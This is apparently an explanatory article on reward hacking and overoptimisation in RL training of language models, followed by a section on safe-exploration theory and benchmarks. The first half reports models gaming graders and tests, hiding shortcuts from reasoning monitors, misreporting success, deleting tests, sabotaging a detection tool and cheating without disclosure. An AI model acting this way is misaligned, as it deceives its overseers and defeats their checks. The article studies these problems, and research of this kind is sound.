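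The answer would still depend on how many attempts the test allows. Suppose reward training raised a model's chance of finding a proof from one in a million to one in ten. With 256 attempts, the model would almost certainly have failed before training, so the proof would look like a new ability, but with ten million attempts it would almost certainly have succeeded already, so the improvement would look like sharpening.

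## Do rewards stay accurate when a model is trained hard against them?

Training on a reward reinforces any behaviour that earns it, including behaviour that doesn't deserve it. A judge that scores nearly all of a model's answers correctly at the start of training may misjudge most of the answers the model writes by the end.

### Why training finds the errors

Suppose a model solves a hard problem correctly once in 1,000 attempts and accidentally passes the check without solving it once in 100. There is then a 91% chance that the first rewarded attempt didn't solve the problem. GRPO reinforces this attempt as strongly as it would a correct solution, so the trick that passed the check becomes more common with each update. Once the model uses the trick every time, all attempts earn the same reward and every advantage is 0. Even a correct solution would then earn no more than the other attempts.

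Sparse rewards make reward hacking more likely, because the model rarely finds a genuine solution that could be reinforced instead of a trick. Better exploration doesn't solve this, since it can find tricks as well as solutions.

With graded scores, the problem is more gradual. Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, and both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 16 answers gets about 2.5 points on average, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. The answer is still better than average, but the score overstates how much better. True quality starts to fall only if the errors grow faster than the quality does. This can easily happen in training, because the model shifts towards kinds of text that weren't in the judge's training data.

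### The rise and fall of true quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how accurate rewards stay under heavy training. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then trained a language model to score well with a proxy and used the large reward model to measure the true quality of its answers.

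The proxy's score kept rising, while true quality rose, peaked and fell. The curve depended on how far the language model had moved from its starting point. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, the gain in true quality was close to

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α describes how useful the proxy is at first, and β describes how quickly its errors outweigh that usefulness. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The table uses the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.4.

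| Distance d | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 149 | 0 |

In this example, a model that trains long enough ends up no better than it started, although its proxy score is higher than ever. For best-of-n sampling, which picks the answer with the highest proxy score, the formula is R(d) = d(α − βd).

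Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. The study probably understates the problem because its measure of true quality was another reward model, so any exploit that worked on both models counted as a real improvement.

### Checks that pass without the task

When tests determine the reward, a model can't exploit a grader's preferences, but the tests may check too little. A model can pass them by writing code that handles only the tested cases, or by changing the tests.

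*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The rate of cheating ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained on simple final rewards. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same pretrained model, cheated 0.6% of the time, according to Paper Notes' summary of the study. V3 also had its own post-training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on rewards. Cheating rates rose as tasks got longer.

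Cheating can also spread between agents. DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 maths conjectures to work on and told them not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and the trick spread within 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported it (Constantin, 2026, *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*). In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

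Some apparent cheating comes from vague instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which GPT-6 Astra played chess against a strong program and was told that the test measured "your ability". The model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. When Hoang defined the phrase to mean the model's own reasoning, it didn't use the engine in any of 5 attempts, and lost. A model trained to use tools could fairly read the original wording as permission to use an engine. But GPT-6 Astra never disclosed the engine in its final answers, which is harder to excuse.

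### Judges with exploitable tastes

A language model judge looks at the whole answer, so it can reject code that passes the tests without solving the problem. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting cheating on programming problems. A language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, while extra hidden tests added very little.

However, their judge looked for cheating by agents that hadn't been trained to get past it. Training gives a model many chances to learn what a judge rewards. OpenAI's summarising models, for example, learned to write longer summaries. Goel and colleagues found the same pattern as Gao and colleagues when they trained a model to write research plans, using a rubric in place of a learned reward model. The grader's scores kept rising after a stronger judge's scores had stopped.

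A monitor that penalises cheating during training can fail in the same way. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier cases in which models learned to cheat too subtly for a judge to notice, or tricked a judge by impersonating it. A monitor that works well early in training can therefore miss most of the cheating later.

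### A penalty that reached the reasoning

A reward can be accurate and still do harm if the training code applies it to the wrong text. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

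The model could avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. A more accurate detector would not have fixed this, because the problem was relying on the model's written reasoning to detect shortcuts. Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI researchers had deliberately produced a similar effect in 2025, when they penalised a model for stating that it intended to cheat and it learned to cheat without saying so.

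The drawback of this rule is that developers have to leave some bad reasoning uncorrected so that they can still read the model's reasoning to find out what the model is doing.

### What a model learns from cheating

A wrongly rewarded attempt might teach a model one trick or something more general. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks with known weaknesses in their checks, taken from Anthropic's own training.

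The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded. When asked to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary chats made it behave well in chats, but some misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. This reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks. The result suggests that the wider misbehaviour came from learning to do something the model took to be forbidden, rather than from the cheating itself. Because the researchers had supplied the tricks and picked the vulnerable tasks, the experiment shows that this can happen but does not measure how often it does.

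*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* found that training a model to imitate mild cheating led it to cheat in ways that required serious harm and evading oversight. The paper cautions that the model may have recognised that it was being tested in some cases.

### Working for the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for a more general tendency they call reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and acts on that. A reward-seeking model may never cheat while the grader is accurate, because it earns the most by doing the task properly. A model can also cheat from habit, for example by always skipping hard tests, without any idea of a grader.

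A reward-seeking model and a model that aims to do what its developers intend earn the same reward, so reward can't be used to distinguish them. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about its grader.

1. Make two copies of a model.
2. Fine-tune one on invented articles and textbooks describing a grader that rewards one style of code, while users or developers prefer another.
3. Fine-tune the other on documents with the two preferences swapped.
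4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each uses the first style.

The difference between the copies is the grader gap:

gap = rate(grader wants it, others don't) − rate(others want it, grader doesn't)

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader over the people it is supposed to serve. The researchers applied the test to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that built its abilities but included no safety training. On 14 coding tests, the average gap grew during the run. The gap changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers.

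Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task.

| Saved version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the main change was that it became honest when it expected honesty to be rewarded. That is reassuring only if someone always grades for honesty.

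The method also detected models that other researchers had trained to cheat. The gap rose from 33 to 86 points for a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but changed far less for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to cheat less thoroughly (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026, the researchers' shorter account).

The trend in o3 comes from a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 before and after training with verifiable rewards, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 probably had far less reward training than o3, so the two results can both be right. Together they suggest that training on rewards doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

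### How often current agents cheat

The safety company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table adds figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report on the test.

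| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating rates among Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so reward training doesn't inevitably produce a high rate. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). That is careless and harmful, but not quite the same as tampering with a score.

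Rates in real use may be quite different, because these tests are designed to elicit misbehavior. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it couldn't get to work.

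### Remedies and their cost in attempts

Developers can reduce reward hacking in several ways, but some of them make the reward sparser.

A stricter check makes rewards sparser. Suppose 5% of attempts pass, but only 1% deserve to. If the check rejects the false passes, the model needs five times as many attempts per success, and the share of 16-attempt groups with no success rises from 44% to 85%. The stricter check is still worth using because the false passes reinforced the wrong behavior, but a model that seemed to be learning well may then hardly learn at all.

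An ensemble uses several judges and rewards an answer only if all of them approve, or takes the lowest of their scores. With five judges, scoring a group of 16 attempts takes 80 judgments instead of 16, but no extra attempts. If each judge independently passes 10% of bad answers, only one bad answer in 100,000 gets past all five. If each also rejects 10% of good answers, only 59% of good answers pass, so the model needs about 1.7 times as many attempts per rewarded success. These figures depend heavily on the judges making different mistakes. Thomas Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles greatly reduced over-optimisation. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found the same year that ensembles didn't eliminate it, because the judges shared some errors.

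Retraining the judge on the model's latest answers exposes it to the model's newest ways of exploiting the reward. Christiano and colleagues found that when they collected all the human comparisons for the game of Pong at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies went on endlessly. Spreading the comparisons over the run needn't require more of them, but people must be available throughout.

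The KL penalty was meant to address this problem, but it also slows learning. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it did not measurably improve true quality at a given distance from the original model, so its effect was much like that of stopping training early. The penalty may help more in other settings, since they tested only a few.

Early stopping reduces the number of attempts used in training. To know when to stop, the developer needs a second, better measure, such as Goel and colleagues' stronger judge. On a task with very sparse rewards, following that measure may mean stopping before the model has learned much.

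Human review uses people's time rather than model attempts. A reviewer has to read about 300 rewarded answers to have a 95% chance of finding a trick that appears in 1% of them, or about 3,000 if it appears in 0.1%. Reading that many is manageable for short programs but not for research plans, which take experts far longer to judge.

Hu and colleagues propose GRAFT, a way to use a monitor without teaching the model to evade it. When the monitor flags an attempt, GRAFT confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters instead of penalising the attempt. The developer removes these parameters after training. In their tests, removing them could also prevent cheating that the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the intended task. They have tried GRAFT only on small models with simple monitors.

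### Can checks keep pace?

People who think rewards stay accurate can point to the low rates of reward hacking in the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models. They can also point out that many flaws in checks are ordinary mistakes. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts past incidents into eight recurring types and turns them into a checklist for designers. Judges also improve as models do. In formal mathematics, a proof checker leaves very little to exploit if the theorem is stated correctly.

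Others expect the checks to become less effective as models are trained harder. In Thaman's tests, even models that almost never cheated did so again on harder versions of the tasks. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as developers scale up reward training and models become better at recognising when they are being tested. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, thinks better engineering by individual companies won't be enough. She told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that it will take a new science and minimum standards enforced equally on everyone.

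The first view is convincing for proofs and reasonably good for software with thorough tests. It is much weaker for essays and research plans, where a more capable model can produce work whose faults its judge can't detect. The low cheating rates don't rule out this problem, because a model that has learned to cheat undetected can get the same score as one that has learned not to cheat. A developer could check for hidden cheating by keeping one monitor out of training and using it only for measurement. This requires no extra attempts, but each time the developer changes the training to improve that monitor's results, the monitor becomes a little more like another reward.

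## What theory says safety constraints cost in learning speed

In the methods described so far, a failed attempt wastes time but does no lasting damage. A robot that reaches a dead end goes back to the entrance and tries again. But a robot can fall off a cliff, and an agent with access to a company's systems can permanently delete files. Safe exploration means keeping such harm within a set limit during training.

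One view is that safety constraints hardly slow learning. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) proves a result of this kind for reward-free learners that start with a safe policy. The opposing view is that some information comes only from risky trials, so a learner that avoids them will learn more slowly or never find the best policy. The theorems on both sides can be right because they use different definitions of safety and different assumptions about the information the learner has at the start.

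### Separating reward from harm

A constrained Markov decision process gives the learner a cost signal as well as a reward. The task is to

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ b

where V_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, V_c(π) is its expected total cost, and b is the limit.

For example, a delivery robot can take a road or a shortcut along a cliff. The road earns 6 points per episode with no falls. The shortcut earns 10 points per episode on average, but the robot falls in 5% of episodes. Each fall counts as 1 toward the limit b, which is 0.01, so the robot may fall at most once per 100 episodes on average.

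Always taking the shortcut breaks the limit. The best policy is to take it at random in 20% of episodes, which gives an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 and an expected reward of 6.8. Without a constraint, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) point out in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that this may not hold with a limit on cost.

The designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each fall. If the penalty is below 80 points, the robot does best by always taking the shortcut, and if it is above 80, by never taking it. At exactly 80, both routes earn the same reward on average, so no fixed penalty makes the 20% policy the only optimal one.

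### Four meanings of "safe"

A safety guarantee can cover only the finished policy, or training as well. The table shows what the robot could do in 1,000 training episodes under each of four common guarantees.

| Guarantee | What the robot may do |
|---|---|
| The final policy meets the limit | Take the shortcut every time and fall about 50 times |
| Violations during training are small in total | Break the limit often at first, then less and less |
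| The policy meets the limit in every episode | Take the shortcut 20% of the time and fall about 10 times |
| No step is unsafe | Never take the shortcut |

A policy that meets the limit in every episode can still lead to falls, because the limit applies to the expected cost. Banning every unsafe step is stricter, but sometimes too strict. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone that may briefly use a lot of power as long as it doesn't drain its battery.

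The total violation depends on whether episodes below the limit can offset those above it. Suppose the robot takes the shortcut in 200 episodes and the road in 800. Each shortcut episode exceeds the limit by 0.04, or 8 in total, and each road episode stays 0.01 below it, also 8 in total. The total violation is zero if the two cancel, but 8 if only the excess counts. A bound on the excess alone is therefore a stronger guarantee, as Efroni and colleagues stress.

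### A price on violations

The Lagrangian method replaces the fixed penalty with a price λ that changes during training.

1. Find the policy that maximises the reward minus λ times the cost.
2. Measure or estimate that policy's expected cost.
3. Update the price to λ + η(V_c(π) − b), or to 0 if the result is negative, where η sets the size of the change.
4. Repeat, and at the end return a random mixture of all the policies found.

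With η at 100, each episode on the shortcut raises the robot's penalty by 4, and each episode on the road lowers it by 1. Starting from a penalty of 0, the robot takes the shortcut 20 times until the penalty reaches 80. After that it takes the shortcut once in every five episodes, which is the right mixture, and the method finds it without anyone having to guess the penalty.

But the robot broke the limit in all of the first 20 episodes, and it still breaks it in every fifth one. The total violation stays at about 0.8 if safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones, but it grows for as long as training continues if only the excess over the limit counts. For Lagrangian methods, Efroni and colleagues could bound only the total with cancellation, while they could bound the excess itself for methods that solve the whole constrained problem before each episode. They still considered Lagrangian methods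 worth analysing because many practical algorithms use them.

### The cost of a strictly safe final policy

In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) worked out how much data a learner needs to find a good policy that meets the limit. Their learner can ask a simulator what happens after any action in any state, so it does no harm while learning. It must find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best possible under the limit. With S states and A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of queries it needs is

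if the policy may exceed the limit by up to ε: SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

if the policy may not exceed the limit at all: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

Here ζ is the slack, which is how far the safest possible policy stays below the limit. If small violations are allowed, the bound is the same as for learning with no constraint. Allowing no violations multiplies the bound by 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²). Vaswani and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this factor on the hardest problems.

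If the cost of each step is at most 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The multiplier depends only on the ratio of the slack to this maximum.

| Slack as a share of the maximum cost | ζ when γ = 0.9 | ζ when γ = 0.99 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1 | 10,000 |

At 100%, the limit is so loose that no policy could break it.

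Learning takes more samples when the slack ζ is small, because a small error in the estimated cost can then lead to a large loss of reward. Suppose the delivery robot is unsure of its risk and aims for a limit of 0.009 instead of 0.01. It can then take the shortcut only 18% of the time, and its reward falls from 6.8 to 6.72. The reward falls by 0.08, which is 80 times the 0.001 change in the limit. This ratio is the Lagrange multiplier that the Lagrangian method settled on. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) shows that it can be as high as 1/(ζ(1 − γ)) when rewards are at most 1 per step. To lose no more than ε in reward, the learner therefore has to know the cost to within about ε(1 − γ)ζ. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so the constraint multiplies it by about 1/((1 − γ)ζ)².

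Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) reports the extra factor of 1/ζ² for tasks that never end. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) removes the simulator, so the learner must gather data by acting. For episodes of H steps, it needs about SAH³/ε² episodes if the final policy may slightly exceed the limit and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if it may not. The second figure is H²/ζ² times the first, which is again a factor of 100 when the slack is 10% of the maximum cost.

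Neither of the strict bounds guarantees safe training. Vaswani and colleagues' learner explores only in a simulator. Liu, Li and Yang's learner can exceed the limit in some episodes and make up for it in others. It returns a mixture of all the policies it tried, which meets the limit on average even if some of those policies don't.

### Safety in every episode

Huang and colleagues required safety during training. Their learner explores without any reward, then has to plan well for whatever reward function it is given later. With high probability, its expected cost must stay within the limit in every exploration episode.

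The learner starts with a policy known to be safe and follows it until its model of the environment is accurate enough to confirm that the policy is safe. From then on, it picks the policy with the most uncertain results among those that would stay within the safety limit even on a pessimistic estimate.

Mixing policies lets the learner learn about a risky policy without breaking the safety limit. Before the delivery robot has tried the shortcut, it has to assume it would fall every time. It can still take the shortcut in 1% of episodes and the road in the rest, which keeps the chance of a fall per episode within the 1% limit. As it learns that the real risk is about 5%, it can raise the shortcut's share to 20%. It then needs five episodes to get as much experience of the shortcut as an unconstrained learner gets in one, so it learns more slowly but can still learn everything.

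That would change if the limit were zero, because the robot could never try the shortcut, even if it was perfectly safe. Huang and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case because it requires some slack.

With total cost scaled to at most 1, their bound on the number of exploration episodes is

HS²A/Δ² · (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

where Δ is the slack of the safest policy and κ is the slack of the policy the learner starts with. Without constraints the bound is HS²A/ε². When ε is small, safety therefore multiplies the bound by about 1/Δ², which is 4 if the slack is 0.5 and 100 if it is 0.1. This is the same form as Vaswani and colleagues' multiplier. If the final policy must also meet a new limit, the bound grows by the inverse square of the smallest slack the learner may face, so with a slack of 0.1 throughout, the total multiplier is 10,000. "Nearly no additional" in the title is accurate only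 if one treats the slack as a fixed constant that isn't too small.

### What a known safe policy provides

A learner with no prior knowledge can't be sure of staying safe even in its first episode, because it doesn't yet know which actions are unsafe. Huang and colleagues therefore say that zero violations can't be guaranteed without prior information. They argue that engineers often already have a safe policy, such as a set of rules for a self-driving car or experts' guidance for a mobile phone network, or can train one by imitating experts.

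*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives safety guarantees that depend on what the learner knows about a safe policy. If the learner knows a policy that stays strictly below the limit, it can meet the limit in every episode with high probability. If it knows only that such a policy exists and how far below the limit it stays, the total violation is guaranteed to remain below a fixed amount however long training lasts, although safe episodes may cancel unsafe ones in this total. For all but one of the earlier methods compared in the paper, the bound on violations grew with the square root of the number of episodes. The remaining method guaranteed zero violations but required the learner to know in advance how each action changes the state.

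In both cases, the bound on regret, the reward lost during learning, is proportional to √K/m, where K is the number of episodes and m is the margin by which the safe policy stays below the limit. If the margin is a tenth as large, the learner needs about 100 times as many episodes for the bound to guarantee the same average regret.

Part of the slowdown comes from waiting. Liu, Zhou and colleagues' learner uses only the safe policy until its cautious estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between the true cost and the limit. For the delivery robot, the midpoint is a 0.5% chance of falling. If the robot judged the road only by counting falls, it would need about 600 runs without a fall to be 95% confident that the risk was that low.

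The bounds described so far grow with the number of states, so they can't be used to forecast the training of a language model, where every new piece of text is a new state. Kitamura and colleagues extended the guarantee to environments with a very large number of states. Their bound depends instead on a set of known features that describe each state and action, but their proof requires the environment to be linear in those features. Their learner rarely has to return to the safe policy, because the number of times it does so grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes.

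They note that every existing method of this kind has regret proportional to 1/m, and that nobody knows whether this is necessary. In the lower bound they cite for single-step tasks, the margin appears only in a term that doesn't grow with training. If that were its only effect, the safety constraint would add almost nothing to average regret over a long enough run. Vaswani and colleagues' lower bound gives some reason to doubt this, although they didn't study learners that start with a safe policy.

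Keeping every step safe requires even more knowledge. The method in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025) compares each action with a known safe action in the same state. Its regret also grows as the safety margin shrinks.

A safe policy can also take over partway through an episode. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the learner adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if it takes its next action and then hands over to the safe policy. If the sum reaches the limit, the safe policy acts instead. With a limit of 1, a learner that has already incurred 0.3 would hand over if the estimate for its next action was 0.8. This keeps every episode within the limit with high probability, as long as the model's uncertainty estimates are well calibrated.

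Constraints can make learning faster. In *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Schiffer and Janson (2025) studied a system whose state is a single number that the controller must keep within a safe range. When the constraint affects the best controller, that controller is no longer a simple linear rule, and they proved that this nonlinearity speeds up learning compared with the unconstrained problem. The result applies only to this simple kind of system.

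### Expanding from a safe set

Other methods start with a few choices known to be safe and gradually add more. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt, which they tested on tasks such as choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. Each choice x has an unknown score f(x) that must never fall below a threshold h. SafeOpt assumes that similar choices have similar scores, so that f changes by at most L per unit of distance. It then treats a new choice x′ as safe if

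l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where x is a choice already known to be safe, l(x) is a cautious estimate of its score and d is the distance between the two.

Suppose a robot explores a hillside where the minimum safe score, h, is 2 and the score changes by at most 1 per metre. If the score at its starting point is at least 5, everywhere within 3 metres is safe. The robot then measures the score at the edge of this area, and if it is 4, the robot can go another 2 metres. SafeOpt repeats this, each time testing the most uncertain choice that might either extend the safe set or be the best.

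Expansion stops wherever the score drops to the threshold. If a ravine separates the robot from a second hill, the robot will never reach it, even if that hill is safer and contains the charger. More samples don't help, because the robot would have to cross the ravine to get the missing information. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best choice that a safe learner could reach, which may be much worse than the best overall.

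Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) adapted the idea to Markov decision processes in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. Their learner visits a state only if it is safe, can be reached through safe states, and allows a safe return. The last condition rules out safe states that the learner could not safely leave. They proved that their method eventually explores every state that meets these conditions, but called the task "hopeless" unless the learner starts somewhere safe.

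*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) presents a newer method of this kind, which finishes exploring after a limited number of steps and then finds a nearly optimal policy. "Nearly optimal" again means close to the best policy that stays within the safe region, so the guarantee doesn't cover whatever the learner loses by staying there.

A robot's safe controller settings may form separate groups, with settings between them that would eventually make it fall. The method in *GoSafe* (2021) can cross some of these gaps by trying settings outside the known group and switching to a backup controller while the robot can still recover. This works because a bad setting takes time to do harm, and because the method has learned which positions the backup can recover from. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) concludes that a learner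 that has to commit to a whole policy in advance can't be expected to find safe policies that are cut off from those it knows.

### Harm that can't be undone

Most bounds on learning with a cost limit assume that each episode starts afresh, which isn't possible after a fall that destroys the only robot. If the limit allows a 1% risk of such a fall per episode, a robot facing that risk every time has a 63% chance of being destroyed within 100 episodes.

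In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that never get to start over. To guarantee that it will approach the best possible behaviour in any environment a computer could simulate, such an agent has to keep trying everything, because any course of action it gives up might have led to something better. Assuming that no course of action earns nearly the maximum reward forever, they prove that an agent with this guarantee will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction, which they count as being incapacitated.

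An agent stuck in a trap still counts as optimal by this standard, because no policy could do better from there. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues think this assumption may have misled researchers studying safe exploration.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. A robot whose designers have told it that falling off cliffs is harmful doesn't need to test this. Their remedy also relies on outside knowledge. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it is guaranteed to do at least as well as the mentor, and it almost stops asking for help. It did better than its mentor in a simple test environment,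 but this isn't guaranteed in general, so it may never discover a better policy that the mentor doesn't know.

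## What experiments show about safety constraints and learning speed

The theorems describe worst cases, and most of them don't apply to neural networks. To measure how a safety limit affects performance in practice, researchers train agents with and without one. They usually compare the reward after a fixed amount of training, which doesn't separate the effect of slower learning from the lower reward available for safe behaviour. The delivery robot can earn at most 6.8 points per episode by behaving safely and 10 by taking the shortcut, so the safe robot would get only 68% of the reward even if it learned instantly.

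### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), described by Ray, Achiam and Amodei in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, has 18 simulated tasks with safety limits for making such comparisons. A simple robot, a wheeled car or a four-legged robot called Doggo has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box without touching things such as vases and moving obstacles. Each combination has an easier version and one with many more dangers. The limit was an average of 25 steps with unsafe contact per 1,000-step episode.

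Ray and colleagues measure safety during training by dividing the total cost by the total number of steps. This cost rate includes early accidents, which a test of the final policy would miss. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks as a percentage of the result for PPO, which did not enforce the limit. TRPO is an older relative of PPO.

| Method | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate in training |
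|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 33% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 78% | 59% | 65% |

The Lagrangian methods nearly kept to the safety limit but lost most of the reward. The Doggo robot provides the best evidence that the limit obstructed learning. PPO taught it to walk and earn high rewards, while the Lagrangian version earned nothing. A robot that can walk should be able to earn some reward safely, so the limit probably stopped Doggo from learning to walk well.

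### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep every policy within the limit during training, instead of waiting for a price on violations to settle. Each update to the current policy π_k solves a small problem:

maximise the estimated gain in reward, subject to

V_c(π_k) + estimated change in cost ≤ b

average KL divergence from π_k ≤ δ

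If the current policy exceeds the safety limit by too much for any small update to fix, the algorithm uses the next update only to reduce the violation, not to increase reward.

The estimates are reliable only for small changes, so the theory guarantees only that the new policy's cost will exceed b by at most √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)². Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose the next action. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, this bound is about 1,400 times ε, which is very loose.

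In its original tests, constrained policy optimization stayed close to the safety limit. A fixed penalty worked much worse for a four-legged robot that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. With a penalty of 1, the robot committed very large safety violations, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. In Safety Gym, however, constrained policy optimization broke the limit on almost every task. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors, which they link to harder tasks. They had also left out a learned predictor of danger that the original version used.

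### Newer benchmarks

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced a successor benchmark, *Safety-Gymnasium*, which many recent papers use in different ways. *CSPO* (2026) uses nine of its tasks, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses eight. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the cost limit to zero. Their scores therefore can't be combined into a ranking of the newest methods.

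Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, compared seven constrained methods more uniformly, most of them from 2019 to 2022. They tested the methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with 500 million steps per run and usually ten runs. No method earned the highest safe reward in all 24 settings. P3O, which raises its penalty while the agent is exceeding the safety limit, did so in eight. The Lagrangian version of PPO was safe in 96% of settings but earned the highest safe reward in only two.

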